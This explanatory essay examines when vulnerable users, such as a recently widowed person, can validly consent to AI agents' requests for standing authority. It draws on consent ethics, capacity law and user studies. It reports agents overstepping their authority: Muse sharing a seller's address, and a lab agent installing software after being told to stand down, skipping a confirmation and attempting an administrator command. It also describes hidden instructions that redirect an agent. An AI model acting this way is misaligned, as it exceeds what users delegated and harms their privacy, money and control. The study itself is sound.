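# Valid consent when AI agents ask vulnerable users for broader authority

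## What does an AI agent's request for authority involve, and what does consent do?

Valid consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A surgeon may operate on a patient who has agreed to it, but operating without consent may be battery. Doctors, judges and philosophers have worked out in some detail when consent is valid, mostly with one human asking another in mind. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending messages, changing files or paying bills. Sometimes it asks for broader authority than it has, and sometimes the user it asks is grieving, dependent on the agent, or under pressure from someone else. Few writers have addressed when such a user's consent is valid, so most of the answer has to come from applying medical and legal rules to a case their makers did not foresee.

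### Permissions and standing authority

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. As Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes it, the agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. The permissions a user grants determine what the agent can see or do along the way. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Georgia Tech privacy researcher Veronica Rivera compares using an agent to handing someone "your keys and a to-do list" and says the risk depends on which keys the user hands over.

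ChatGPT users can set how much authority the agent has over each connected app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from "Always ask", through permission to read and permission for low-risk actions, to "Allow all actions". Before the agent acts, a card may appear that names the app and the proposed action. The user can decline, choose "Allow once" or, on some personal accounts, choose "Always allow", which lets supported actions go ahead without repeated prompts.

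"Allow once" is a one-off approval. "Always allow" creates standing authority, a permission that covers future actions without a new request. Both choices can appear in the same permission request, but they call for different judgements. When approving a single payment, the user can check the payee and the amount. To grant standing authority, the user must judge actions that nobody has proposed yet, in circumstances that may have changed by the time the agent acts.

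In an authority request, an agent asks for wider permissions than it now has, often because it has met an obstacle. In an example from Anthropic, an agent is filing travel receipts when the company's system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly limit. The agent does not know the limit, so it pauses and asks whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. An approval card can also turn a small request into a large one, as when the user needs a single message sent but the same tap also permits all later messages. Some agents also raise matters unprompted. Meta (2026) says that Muse, the personal agent it launched in September, makes suggestions, keeps working after the user closes the app, and comes back when it needs approval. OpenAI sells always-on agents called dots, which take on "ongoing responsibility" within limits that the user defines, according to its *How we build safety,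 security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

Developers have two reasons to favour broad grants of authority. An agent with more access can do more, as CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* points out, and people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, as Meta executives told the reporter of Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Developers can still offer narrower grants, as Muse does by letting users limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Users bear most of the risk of broad grants. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop of thirty experts that added permissions give agents more autonomy and expose users to more security and privacy risks.

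Revoking a permission also does not fully undo it. Changing an app's permission in ChatGPT does not disconnect the app; the user has to do that separately. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card will read the card's whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

### The widowed user

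In a hypothetical case, a person widowed three weeks ago has an assistant that is allowed to read email and draft replies. At 2 a.m. the bank sends an overdraft notice. The assistant then asks for standing authority to pay bills, move money between the user's accounts and write to creditors, and the user says yes.

The timing of the request is plausible. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reports that ChatGPT can already run tasks when an event occurs as well as on a schedule, and one of OpenAI's examples starts from an incoming email. The power to move money is less plausible. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that in one week of October 2026, JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said that outside agents cannot move customers' money, though authorised connectors may still read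 balances. JPMorgan's ban extends to paying bills from customer accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The case therefore requires a bank with looser rules or an agent that the bank itself supplies. At the four banks, the user's consent would grant a power to move money that the agent could not use, while the power to write to creditors would take effect at once.

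The user would probably give that last power too little attention at 2 a.m. A transfer between the user's own accounts is usually easy to reverse, but a letter to a creditor may not be, because it might accept a repayment plan or offer to settle a debt that belonged to the late spouse alone. The request combines three powers with quite different risks in one question.

### What the yes would change

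According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one party consents to another party's doing something to them, under a certain description of the act. A substantial intervention in a capable adult's body or private sphere is impermissible without their valid consent, even if it is meant to help and experts recommend it. Philosophers sometimes speak of consent's moral "magic" because a person's agreement changes the same act from wrong to right. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes consent as a "permissive gateway" through which others get access to what would otherwise be off limits.

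Most of this literature is about bodies. Extending it to a bank account and an inbox is a short step, since most people would count both as part of their private sphere. The extension doesn't require deciding whether software can wrong a person, because the company that runs the agent certainly can. If the assistant moved the widowed user's savings without valid consent, the user would have a complaint even if every transfer had been sensible.

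The description of the act fixes the scope of consent, meaning the acts and circumstances that the consent covers. A user who agrees to "help with the bills" has not obviously agreed to letters about a dead spouse's debts.

For consent to be valid, three conditions have to hold:

- The person has decision-making capacity, the ability to make this particular decision at this particular time. Someone may be well able to choose a funeral reading and unable, the same night, to weigh a grant of power over their savings.
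- The person understands enough about what they are agreeing to, including its main risks. Disclosure alone does not secure this, because people can read an accurate explanation and come away with a false belief.
- The choice is voluntary, meaning that it is the person's own and that nobody else controls it. Coercion defeats voluntariness by threatening to make the person worse off than they are entitled to be; undue influence, which has a legal doctrine of its own, does so by pressure or misuse of trust that overbears independent judgment, without needing a threat.

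These conditions come in degrees, and the degree needed for valid consent depends on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that medicine needs the most robust consent where an intervention is risky, has a large impact or involves something very private, and where the practitioner has a conflict of interest or is unsupervised. A nurse drawing blood, for example, does not have to explain the remote dangers of a clean needle. By the same reasoning, an assistant's request to see tomorrow's calendar requires little of each condition, while a request for continuing control of money and correspondence requires much more.

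Standing authority raises a further difficulty, which has a rough counterpart in medicine. Bioethicists usually disapprove of patients agreeing in advance to whatever the doctor thinks best, and prefer specific consent to each decision. But since 2018, US federal rules have let people who give blood samples to a study authorise their use in future studies, and many patients would rather leave some choices to their doctors. Delegation is relatively easy to accept when the patient tells the doctor to decide unless the patient asks to take over again. Patients may be unable to fully waive their right to revoke that authority. If the parallel holds, breadth alone does not make standing authority invalid, but its validity depends heavily on the user's continuing ability to notice what the agent is doing and stop it.

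### Why ask at all

The simplest reason for requiring consent is that it protects people from harm, since they usually know their own interests better than others do and care about them more. But protection doesn't explain every case. Doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a life-saving transfusion if the patient has full capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also discusses future patients who refuse treatment that a reliable algorithm predicts they will be glad to have had. If protection were the only reason for consent, an assistant with an excellent record on household bills could act without asking for it.

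Autonomy fills much of that gap. On this view, consent matters because people are entitled to run their own lives by their own plans, even badly. The view has trouble with a different patient, who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple factual mistake. That refusal is hardly an autonomous choice, yet medical practice forbids forcing the operation on the patient. A person's refusal can therefore be binding even when their consent would not be. If the widowed user refuses the assistant's request at 2 a.m., the assistant keeps its old permissions and no test of the user's capacity is needed. If the user agrees, such a test, or something like it, is needed.

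A third rationale for requiring consent is that it protects people from deceit, coercion and exploitation. This rationale focuses on the asker's conduct rather than the user's mind. It explains why a company may not time a request to catch people at their weakest. It explains less well why a doctor who has given an honest and excellent explanation should try again if the patient has misunderstood a serious risk. It also does not easily explain the case of a kidney donor who agrees only because relatives have coerced them. The surgeon has abused nobody but still has strong reason not to rely on the donor's consent.

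In the overdraft case, these rationales can support different conclusions. Accepting the request may protect the user if a fee is due in the morning and the assistant is competent. Accepting it is also consistent with preventing abuse if the request was honest and not timed to exploit the user. But if the user did not understand what authority they were giving the assistant, there is no autonomous decision to respect. A developer who checks only for good outcomes, or only for honest wording, will still treat that user's agreement as valid consent.

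### Recorded consent

A system log can record that a user tapped "Always allow", but not whether the consent was valid. Pistilli and Trevelin make a similar point about the collection of personal data in generative AI, arguing that a click on "I agree" does not by itself supply the moral weight that consent carries. A case has already arisen with consumer agents too.

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day a stranger was standing outside his house late at night. Grantham-Philips reports that Muse had struck a deal, given out the address and messaged the buyer that Robb was there, without his knowledge. Meta traced the disclosure to "always allow" permissions Robb had granted when he first connected the agent. He had also put his pickup address in its reply template. But he had assumed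 Muse would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

Whether Robb validly consented to the disclosure depends on a dispute that medicine has not settled. If valid consent requires actual comprehension, he did not consent, because he misunderstood the central feature of the permission. Other philosophers hold that a fair opportunity to understand is enough, in which case the answer depends on how clearly the permission screen explained what he was allowing. The second view is more favorable to developers, but it protects them less than it may seem to when users are vulnerable, because an explanation that gives a rested reader a fair chance to understand may give almost none to someone three weeks bereaved and reading at 2 a.m.

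Muse made a clearer mistake with a different item when it suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error. The suggestion was outside the scope of what Robb had agreed to, so even valid consent would not have covered it.

### Three kinds of vulnerability

Robb said things could have gone far worse if the stranger had turned up at the house of "someone more vulnerable". For the purposes of consent, a vulnerable user is one who is less able to protect their own interests because of distress, dependence on the agent or outside pressure. Vulnerability may last only a night, and it can affect someone who runs a business competently by day. It can also depend on the decision, so a person may be vulnerable when deciding about money but not when deciding about dinner. The users discussed here are adults, since children fall under separate age rules.

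The widowed user's case has a variant for each kind:

- Variant A is distress alone. The user is grieving and the overdraft notice has frightened them, but they have no special attachment to the assistant and nobody else is involved. The doubts are about capacity and understanding.
- In variant B the user has confided in the agent nightly for months, since well before the death. Jenkins and colleagues note that people often disclose sensitive information to AI applications out of anthropomorphic trust, that is, trust of the kind they would give a person. Here the asker is also the confidant, so the agent's own influence comes into question.
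- In variant C a relative is pressing the user to agree. The agent may have asked honestly and explained everything well, and its position resembles that of the surgeon with the coerced donor.

Real cases will mix these, and in variant C the user's grief may well make it easier for the relative to prevail. They also last for different lengths of time. The pressure in variant C may lift when the relative goes home. A night's sleep may help the user in variant A, though waiting means another day's overdraft charges. In variant B, waiting may not help, because the user will be talking to the same agent again tomorrow night.

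## Do users understand what they approve?

If the widowed user did not understand the assistant's request, their agreement authorised very little. Grief is only one reason people fail to understand a request. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups measured how ordinary users and software professionals answer agents' requests. Many participants did badly, even though no group set out to recruit people in distress.

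### Single requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

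Testers refused the dangerous commands 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated check, which reviews each proposed action in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. That included 800 commands that testers had approved. The check missed only 6 that testers refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

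Anthropic published these figures from a test of its own product to explain why the automated check was becoming the default. The testers did only coding work, on projects that weren't their own, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. People deciding about their own savings might read more closely. The testers were not selected for distress, so the result doesn't measure how much worse a grieving person would do. But low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

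Some of the testers who approved presumably misread the command, and others never read it. If consent requires actually understanding the danger, neither group consented to it. Both arguably had a fair opportunity to understand it, since the command was on the screen. But a person's fifty-first prompt in one sitting probably doesn't give them that opportunity, and the developer decides how often the agent asks.

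Figures from everyday use of Claude Code are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users reject only 3% of single permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most prompts concern safe, routine commands. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A plan offers more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so the 39% does not measure how often users catch danger, but it suggests that they still exercise judgement when asked about the direction of the work. The assistant's request in the overdraft case has consequences as broad as a plan's, but it could appear to the user as a card with a button.

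Many Claude Code users have also granted standing authority with little sign that they knew how far it extended. By June 2026, about half of those working from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much, such as one permitting anything run through Python. That rule looks narrow because it names one tool, but a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Access to an inbox also grants more than it appears to, since whoever can read someone's email can often reset the passwords to their other accounts.

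Prompts can also be too obscure for users to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

### Whether more information helps

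Approval rates measure understanding only indirectly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) also tested comprehension. Its 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. Each used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
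|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts reduced unsafe approvals further, but this reduction may be due to chance because its uncertainty range includes zero. People who saw the fullest information took about twice as long as those who saw a short description. Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

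*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people outside the software industry, who are closer to the widowed user. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's tasks, such as reading recent bank transactions or adding $12 travel insurance to a trip. One group approved or refused every action, and approved 40% of the seven extra ones. A second group decided only the actions that an automated reviewer referred to them, and approved 46% of the extra ones. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. When those rules required them to decide on an extra action, they approved it 67% of the time.

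These percentages are not error rates, because a traveller may want the insurance and, by approving it, may validly give the agent new authority. More worryingly, participants in the third group were asked to decide on 56 extra actions that they had ruled out before the task, and they approved 24. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the group whose rules let the most extra actions through, so feeling in control is weak evidence that users understood what they allowed.

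People's beliefs about what an agent needs also affect what they grant it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 205 people which personal data a fictional assistant could share. The study first primed them to think about privacy and warned them that the assistant might collect data it did not need. No participant set appropriate permissions throughout. Participants shared unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary. A request is itself some reason to think that the agent needs what it asks for, so users who cannot judge for themselves what the task requires are badly placed to refuse.

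Technical knowledge protects users only partly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 73% believed they fully understood how their agents behave, though almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Among the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The reality is probably worse, since people tend to flatter themselves in such answers. But 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information, and the widowed user's assistant already had that access before it asked for more.

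### Permissions that users cannot see or withdraw

Reading a permission carefully does not help if its label is wrong. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let each user set limits on an agent. They also tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended either to ask users for approval constantly or to let an automated reviewer decide, with little explanation or control for the user.

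In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner chose the "Needs approval" setting, but the agent still created an email draft without asking. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool altogether. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, kept its access to a folder throughout the session, and they found no way to withdraw it within the app. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, they could not set permissions at all, and the agent opened Gmail freely. These products change quickly, so some of these problems may have been fixed. But an attentive user who relied on the "Needs approval" label would have been wrong about what they had allowed, and the developer would have been at fault.

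Valid standing authority seems to depend on the user's continuing ability to stop the agent, which most of the 21 research proposals neglect. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two others turn the user's answer to one request into a rule for later ones, with no way to prevent or reverse it, so a person could approve one payment and create standing authority without knowing it. Five of the 21 infer what the user would permit from context, without asking.

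### Open-ended authority

The evidence so far mostly concerns actions that someone could describe when asking for approval. With standing authority, often nobody can describe the actions beforehand, partly because of how agents work. Wu and colleagues explain that permission at installation works when a program's needs are known in advance, but an agent often discovers what it needs while working. If consent were valid only when the user understood each future act, it could never be valid for standing authority, a power of attorney, or a patient's instruction to let the doctor decide.

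English law uses a less demanding test for whether a patient has consented at all. In *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981), a patient sued after injections for chronic pain left her leg numb. The judge held that consent is real, and the treatment is not battery, once the patient has been told "in broad terms" what kind of procedure the doctor intends and has agreed to it. A patient can therefore give real consent without understanding every risk, but may still have a claim in negligence if the doctor should have said more about the risks.

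This test was not made for AI agents. A doctor can state the nature of a pain-blocking injection in one sentence, but "manage my money" gives a purpose without specifying the acts. The nearest equivalent to knowing a procedure in broad terms is probably knowing the limits of the authority: which accounts it covers, what kinds of act, how much money, who can be contacted and when it ends. Someone who lets an assistant pay existing household bills of up to $200 each from one account doesn't know which bills will arrive, but has a fair idea of the worst that can happen. Someone who lets it write to creditors doesn't have that idea unless they know that a letter can commit them to a debt. The widowed user might therefore understand the power to pay bills well enough but hardly understand the power to write letters, even though a single approval grants both.

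One difficulty with this answer is that limits on single acts do not limit their combined effect. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The user has allowed both the sending and the recipient, but sending this report would disclose the raw data the user wanted to withhold. In the widowed user's case, reading email and writing to creditors are each easy to understand, but together they would let the assistant tell a creditor about a life insurance payment it found in the inbox.

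Even a user who understands a limit can be wrong about the agent's powers if the software doesn't enforce it. Yan built software that sorts an agent's tools into plain categories so that a rule such as "never delete" can apply to all of them. In a simulation, such rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

Most people in Yan's third group avoided open-ended grants when given the choice. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules and "allow" for only 10. Yan points out that they were setting general rules without knowing what cases would come up, so putting off the decision may have seemed reasonable. Their later approvals show that postponing a decision does not guarantee a better one, but it does let the user see the actual payment or letter before deciding.

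### Scope of consent

Someone has to judge whether an act falls within a permission, and in practice it is often the agent. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case at a university laboratory where this judgement went badly wrong. The lab's main agent had recommended installing some software. The lead researcher decided against it for the time being, and a second agent, responsible for oversight, told the main agent to stand down. The main agent acknowledged the message.

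Six hours later the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same software for discussion and asked whether the agent had any insights from the day. The agent presented the software as the answer to a configuration problem. The researcher replied "continué", meaning roughly "keep talking". The agent answered that it would install the software "with your approval", but began installing it in the same turn, without waiting for a reply.

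The first attempt stopped at a confirmation question. The agent ran the command again with an option that skipped the question, installed 107 components and overwrote the lab's register of agent skills. It then installed a system-wide package, tried to set up account access and attempted an administrator command, which the system blocked. After about twelve minutes, the researcher noticed and told it to stop. The agent never asked again before moving to a more powerful kind of action.

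The agent never properly asked for permission, so the researcher had no request to misunderstand. The word "continué" was at most agreement to carry on with the conversation, but the agent treated it as agreement to something else. Even a clear yes to the first installation would not have covered an administrator command, and the earlier decision against the software should have made the agent more cautious about reading a vague word as approval. This was one incident, with an older model and very loose controls, so it cannot show how common such mistakes are.

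Automated checks have trouble with scope too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the company's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, the check accepted this as permission to overwrite the existing version history. The sample is small. But the 89% figure from the later experiment came from clearly dangerous commands, so it may not apply to a letter to a creditor, which usually looks harmless.

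*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) directly measures overstepping by AI agents. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. For each task, they specified what the user had asked for, what would count as finishing, and which acts were unauthorized. In one example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. She loses nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions.

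Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software setups. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and extra reasoning made almost no difference. In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). An unauthorised act occurred in 19.1% of completed runs, so finishing the task did not show that an agent had stayed within its authority.

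Zhang and colleagues go too far in inferring that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one, because they built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each. But they may also have missed some unauthorised acts, since they counted only those they had listed beforehand. Their 19.2% figure is best taken as evidence that current agents often misjudge the scope of their authority when under pressure to exceed it.

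Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is a correlation, and more cautious agents may both consult more and overstep less. The simulated user in these tests refused every unauthorised act that an agent proposed, whereas Yan's participants approved between 40% and 67% of the out-of-scope actions put to them. Consultation protects users' boundaries only if they refuse actions that cross them, and we can't assume they will late at night.

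Other research suggests that people often mean something narrower than their words. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for everyday tasks, including drafting and sending an email to a professor. All 20 named the lack of a final check as the riskiest part of the email task, although the task was to have the email sent and most thought its content acceptable. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still expecting a review first. Matt Robb had assumed much the same about Muse. Regret alone doesn't make consent invalid, but if users commonly assume there will be a last check, a developer can't safely treat "send it" as agreement to skip that check.

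Records of real failures fit this pattern. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents. They at first separated incidents in which agents exceeded their authority from those in which users could not tell what their agent was able to do. They then merged the two groups as "boundary violation", because in both the agent went beyond what users understood they had delegated. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 498 cases in which agents went outside the intended task and 276 in which they took consequential or hard-to-reverse steps without asking, compared with 81 in which they asked unnecessarily.

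### Fewer prompts and larger grants

Developers are now removing many routine prompts. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. Given how testers performed, the change probably protects users better from plainly dangerous commands.

If a user wrongly approves one payment, the mistake affects only that payment, and the next prompt gives them a chance to notice it. A mistaken grant of standing authority affects every payment until the user finds out, perhaps from a bank statement weeks later. Routine prompts are annoying, but they also show people what their agent does. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied built their understanding mainly from what they could watch and review. A user who has seen few individual actions has less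 experience to draw on when the agent asks for broad authority.

Fewer interruptions should make people more attentive to each request, but the gain is probably limited. Even early in a session, before they had tired from answering 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands. If the widowed user's assistant no longer asks about individual bills, the 2 a.m. request may be the last one the user sees for some time, and their consent to everything the assistant does afterwards depends on how well they understood that request.

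## Can a person in distress make this decision?

Most of the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment could probably have understood them if they had read more slowly. A capable user who misunderstands a request needs a better explanation, but a user who lacks decision-making capacity, the ability to make the decision, cannot validly consent at the time, however well the assistant explains the request. In variant A of the widowed user's case, the user is grieving and frightened, and nobody is pressing them to agree. Medicine has tests for whether such a person can consent, and some evidence about how distressed people perform on them.

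### The four abilities

The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso developed the most influential model of capacity. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, lists its four abilities and the questions a clinician can use to test them:

- Understanding is the ability to grasp the basic meaning of the relevant information. The clinician asks patients to say in their own words what is wrong, what the treatment involves, what its risks and benefits are, and what the alternatives are, including no treatment.
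- Appreciation is the ability to see that the information applies to oneself. The clinician asks what patients believe is wrong with them, what they think the treatment will do for them, and why they think the doctor recommended it.
- Reasoning is the ability to compare the options and their consequences. The clinician asks how patients reached their decision and what makes the chosen option better than another.
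- Expressing a choice means stating a decision clearly. The clinician asks whether patients have decided and what they have decided. Frequent reversals caused by a psychiatric or neurological condition may be a sign of incapacity.

A person can understand what they are told about their situation without appreciating that it applies to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes a confused elderly woman whose feet are gangrenous. She can repeat that her surgeons want to amputate and that they think she may otherwise die, but she doesn't believe them and talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

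The reasoning test assesses how people decide, because patients have a right to make choices that others find unreasonable. A user who taps "Allow" has expressed a choice, but the tap is very little evidence that they have the other three abilities.

Clinicians judge capacity badly when they rely on their general impression of a patient. When five physicians watched videotaped assessments, their agreement was no better than chance, at 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Giving physicians specific legal standards raised agreement to 0.46. The most widely used formal instrument, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, is a structured interview that takes about 20 minutes. It scores each ability, but the assessor still has to weigh the scores alongside other evidence. Appelbaum receives fees from sales of the instrument's manual, though several research groups have found high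 agreement between people who score the interview.

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, capacity depends on whether a person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. Some researchers equate this test with the model based on understanding, appreciation, reasoning and choice. They argue that people don't use information unless they accept that it is true of themselves, and that weighing options is a large part of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no real consensus on whether the two are equivalent. Retention could matter at 2 a.m., when an exhausted user may follow each sentence of an explanation but forget the beginning by the end.

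The Act also requires that the inability result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The disturbance can be temporary, but ordinary grief may not count as a disturbance. A bereaved user who cannot weigh a decision might therefore have capacity under the Act and still give morally doubtful consent.

### One decision at one time

Many legal systems presume that adults can make their own decisions. Doctors do not have to test every patient, and Appelbaum thinks only people whose abilities are at the very bottom of the range should count as incapable. Philosophers similarly accept that any theory of capacity must find most adults capable of most decisions. The widowed user therefore doesn't have to prove that they are capable. Their grief and the hour may be reasons to look more closely, but the user is presumed capable until someone finds an actual failure of ability.

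Capacity is specific to a decision and a time, so a person can lose it and regain it. A patient may be drowsy after a dose of medicine and clear-headed before the next, and someone with moderate dementia may manage a decision at home that they could not manage on an unfamiliar hospital ward. Doctors once used general tests of mental function to determine whether a patient could consent. They now need to assess whether the patient can make the particular decision, because some decisions are harder than others.

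A person can have the capacity to make one medical decision but not another. *Cross-sectional study on the dissociation of decision-making capacity for antipsychotic treatment* (2023) tested whether people with schizophrenia could consent to antipsychotic drugs and to a COVID-19 vaccination. About a third of those with reduced capacity to consent to the drugs could still consent to the vaccination. Difficulty with the antipsychotic decision was associated with poor insight into the illness, while difficulty with the vaccination decision was associated with weaker cognition. A choice that requires people to recognise something painful about their own condition may be harder than one that requires only concentration.

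Although abilities come in degrees, the judgement about whether a person can make a particular decision has to be yes or no, because someone must have the final say. The widowed user either can or cannot authorise the assistant to write to creditors tonight. Whether they can authorise it to pay a bill is a separate judgement.

### What studies of depressed and ill people found

Serious illness often removes the capacity to consent. Appelbaum reviews a study of 302 acutely ill medical inpatients in which as many as 48% were unable to consent to treatment, and the clinical teams had identified only about a quarter of them. But the patients who lacked capacity most commonly had neurological or infectious diseases, which can affect the brain directly. Researchers have found no link between incapacity and unstable angina, diabetes or HIV in people without cognitive impairment. These conditions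 can be frightening, so many people can evidently still make decisions about an illness they fear.

Depression is a closer comparison with grief, though still an imperfect one. The largest body of evidence comes from the study reported in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III* (Grisso and Appelbaum, 1995), which found that about 25% of patients hospitalised with depression had problems with the abilities needed for treatment decisions, roughly half the proportion among patients with schizophrenia. Appelbaum's later review gives a figure of 20 to 25% for depressed inpatients, but this counts anyone impaired in at least one ability, and some of those people would still have legal capacity. Even among people ill enough to be in hospital, a diagnosis of depression is a poor guide to whether a particular person can decide.

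Outpatients did better still. *Competence of Depressed Patients for Consent to Research* (Appelbaum, Grisso and colleagues, 1999) tested 26 women with recurrent major depression who had joined a study of psychotherapy. Their average age was 39 and their depression was moderate, averaging 18 on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of severity. The researchers used a version of the MacArthur interview for decisions about research and repeated it eight to ten weeks later.

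| Ability | Average score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 23.3 | 26 |
| Appreciation | 4.9 | 6 |
| Reasoning | 6.5 | 8 |

Scores stayed about the same at the second interview, and women with more severe symptoms scored no lower. But one woman averaged less than a partly correct answer on the appreciation questions, and two did on the reasoning questions.

The result is less reassuring than the averages suggest. All 26 women had moderate depression, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of severe depression. They had also heard two full explanations of the psychotherapy study before the first interview, which repeated the main points. The widowed user has had only one explanation, on a screen in the middle of the night.

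Many of the women lost marks on the same point. The study would eventually assign the frequency of their therapy at random, but some thought that their own needs would affect it. The researchers suggest that a safety provision may have confused them, or that they may have assumed, as research participants often do, that anyone treating them would tailor the treatment to them. All six women who had taken part in research before got full marks on appreciation, although six is too few to support a firm conclusion. Matt Robb made a similar assumption about Muse, and he wasn't depressed, as far as anyone has reported. When people don't fully understand an unfamiliar arrangement, they seem to assume that the other party will do what a considerate helper would, even if they aren't in distress.

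These studies show that neither a diagnosis nor visible distress is enough to establish that someone lacks capacity. However, none of them tested recently bereaved people or anyone deciding about control of their money. Many of the patients also had a clinician in the room and time to answer, so the results don't show that a bereaved person can weigh an AI agent's request for standing authority at 2 a.m.

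### Emotions that the tests may miss

High scores are convincing only to people who think the four abilities are the right ones to test. Critics of the model point out that it doesn't directly test emotion. A depressed person may understand every risk and know that it applies to them, but give it little weight because they no longer care much what happens to them. Some theorists would also test whether severely depressed people can imagine themselves in the future, which hopelessness can make difficult.

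Fear can produce a similar gap. In *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, Culver and Gert (1990) imagine a depressed patient who wants to live and knows that electroconvulsive therapy would probably cure him, and that without treatment he has a 20 to 30% chance of dying. He calls his fear of the procedure stupid but still can't bring himself to sign the form. On most accounts he has capacity. Conversely, the widowed user could know that the assistant's request is too broad but agree to it because another message from the bank would be unbearable.

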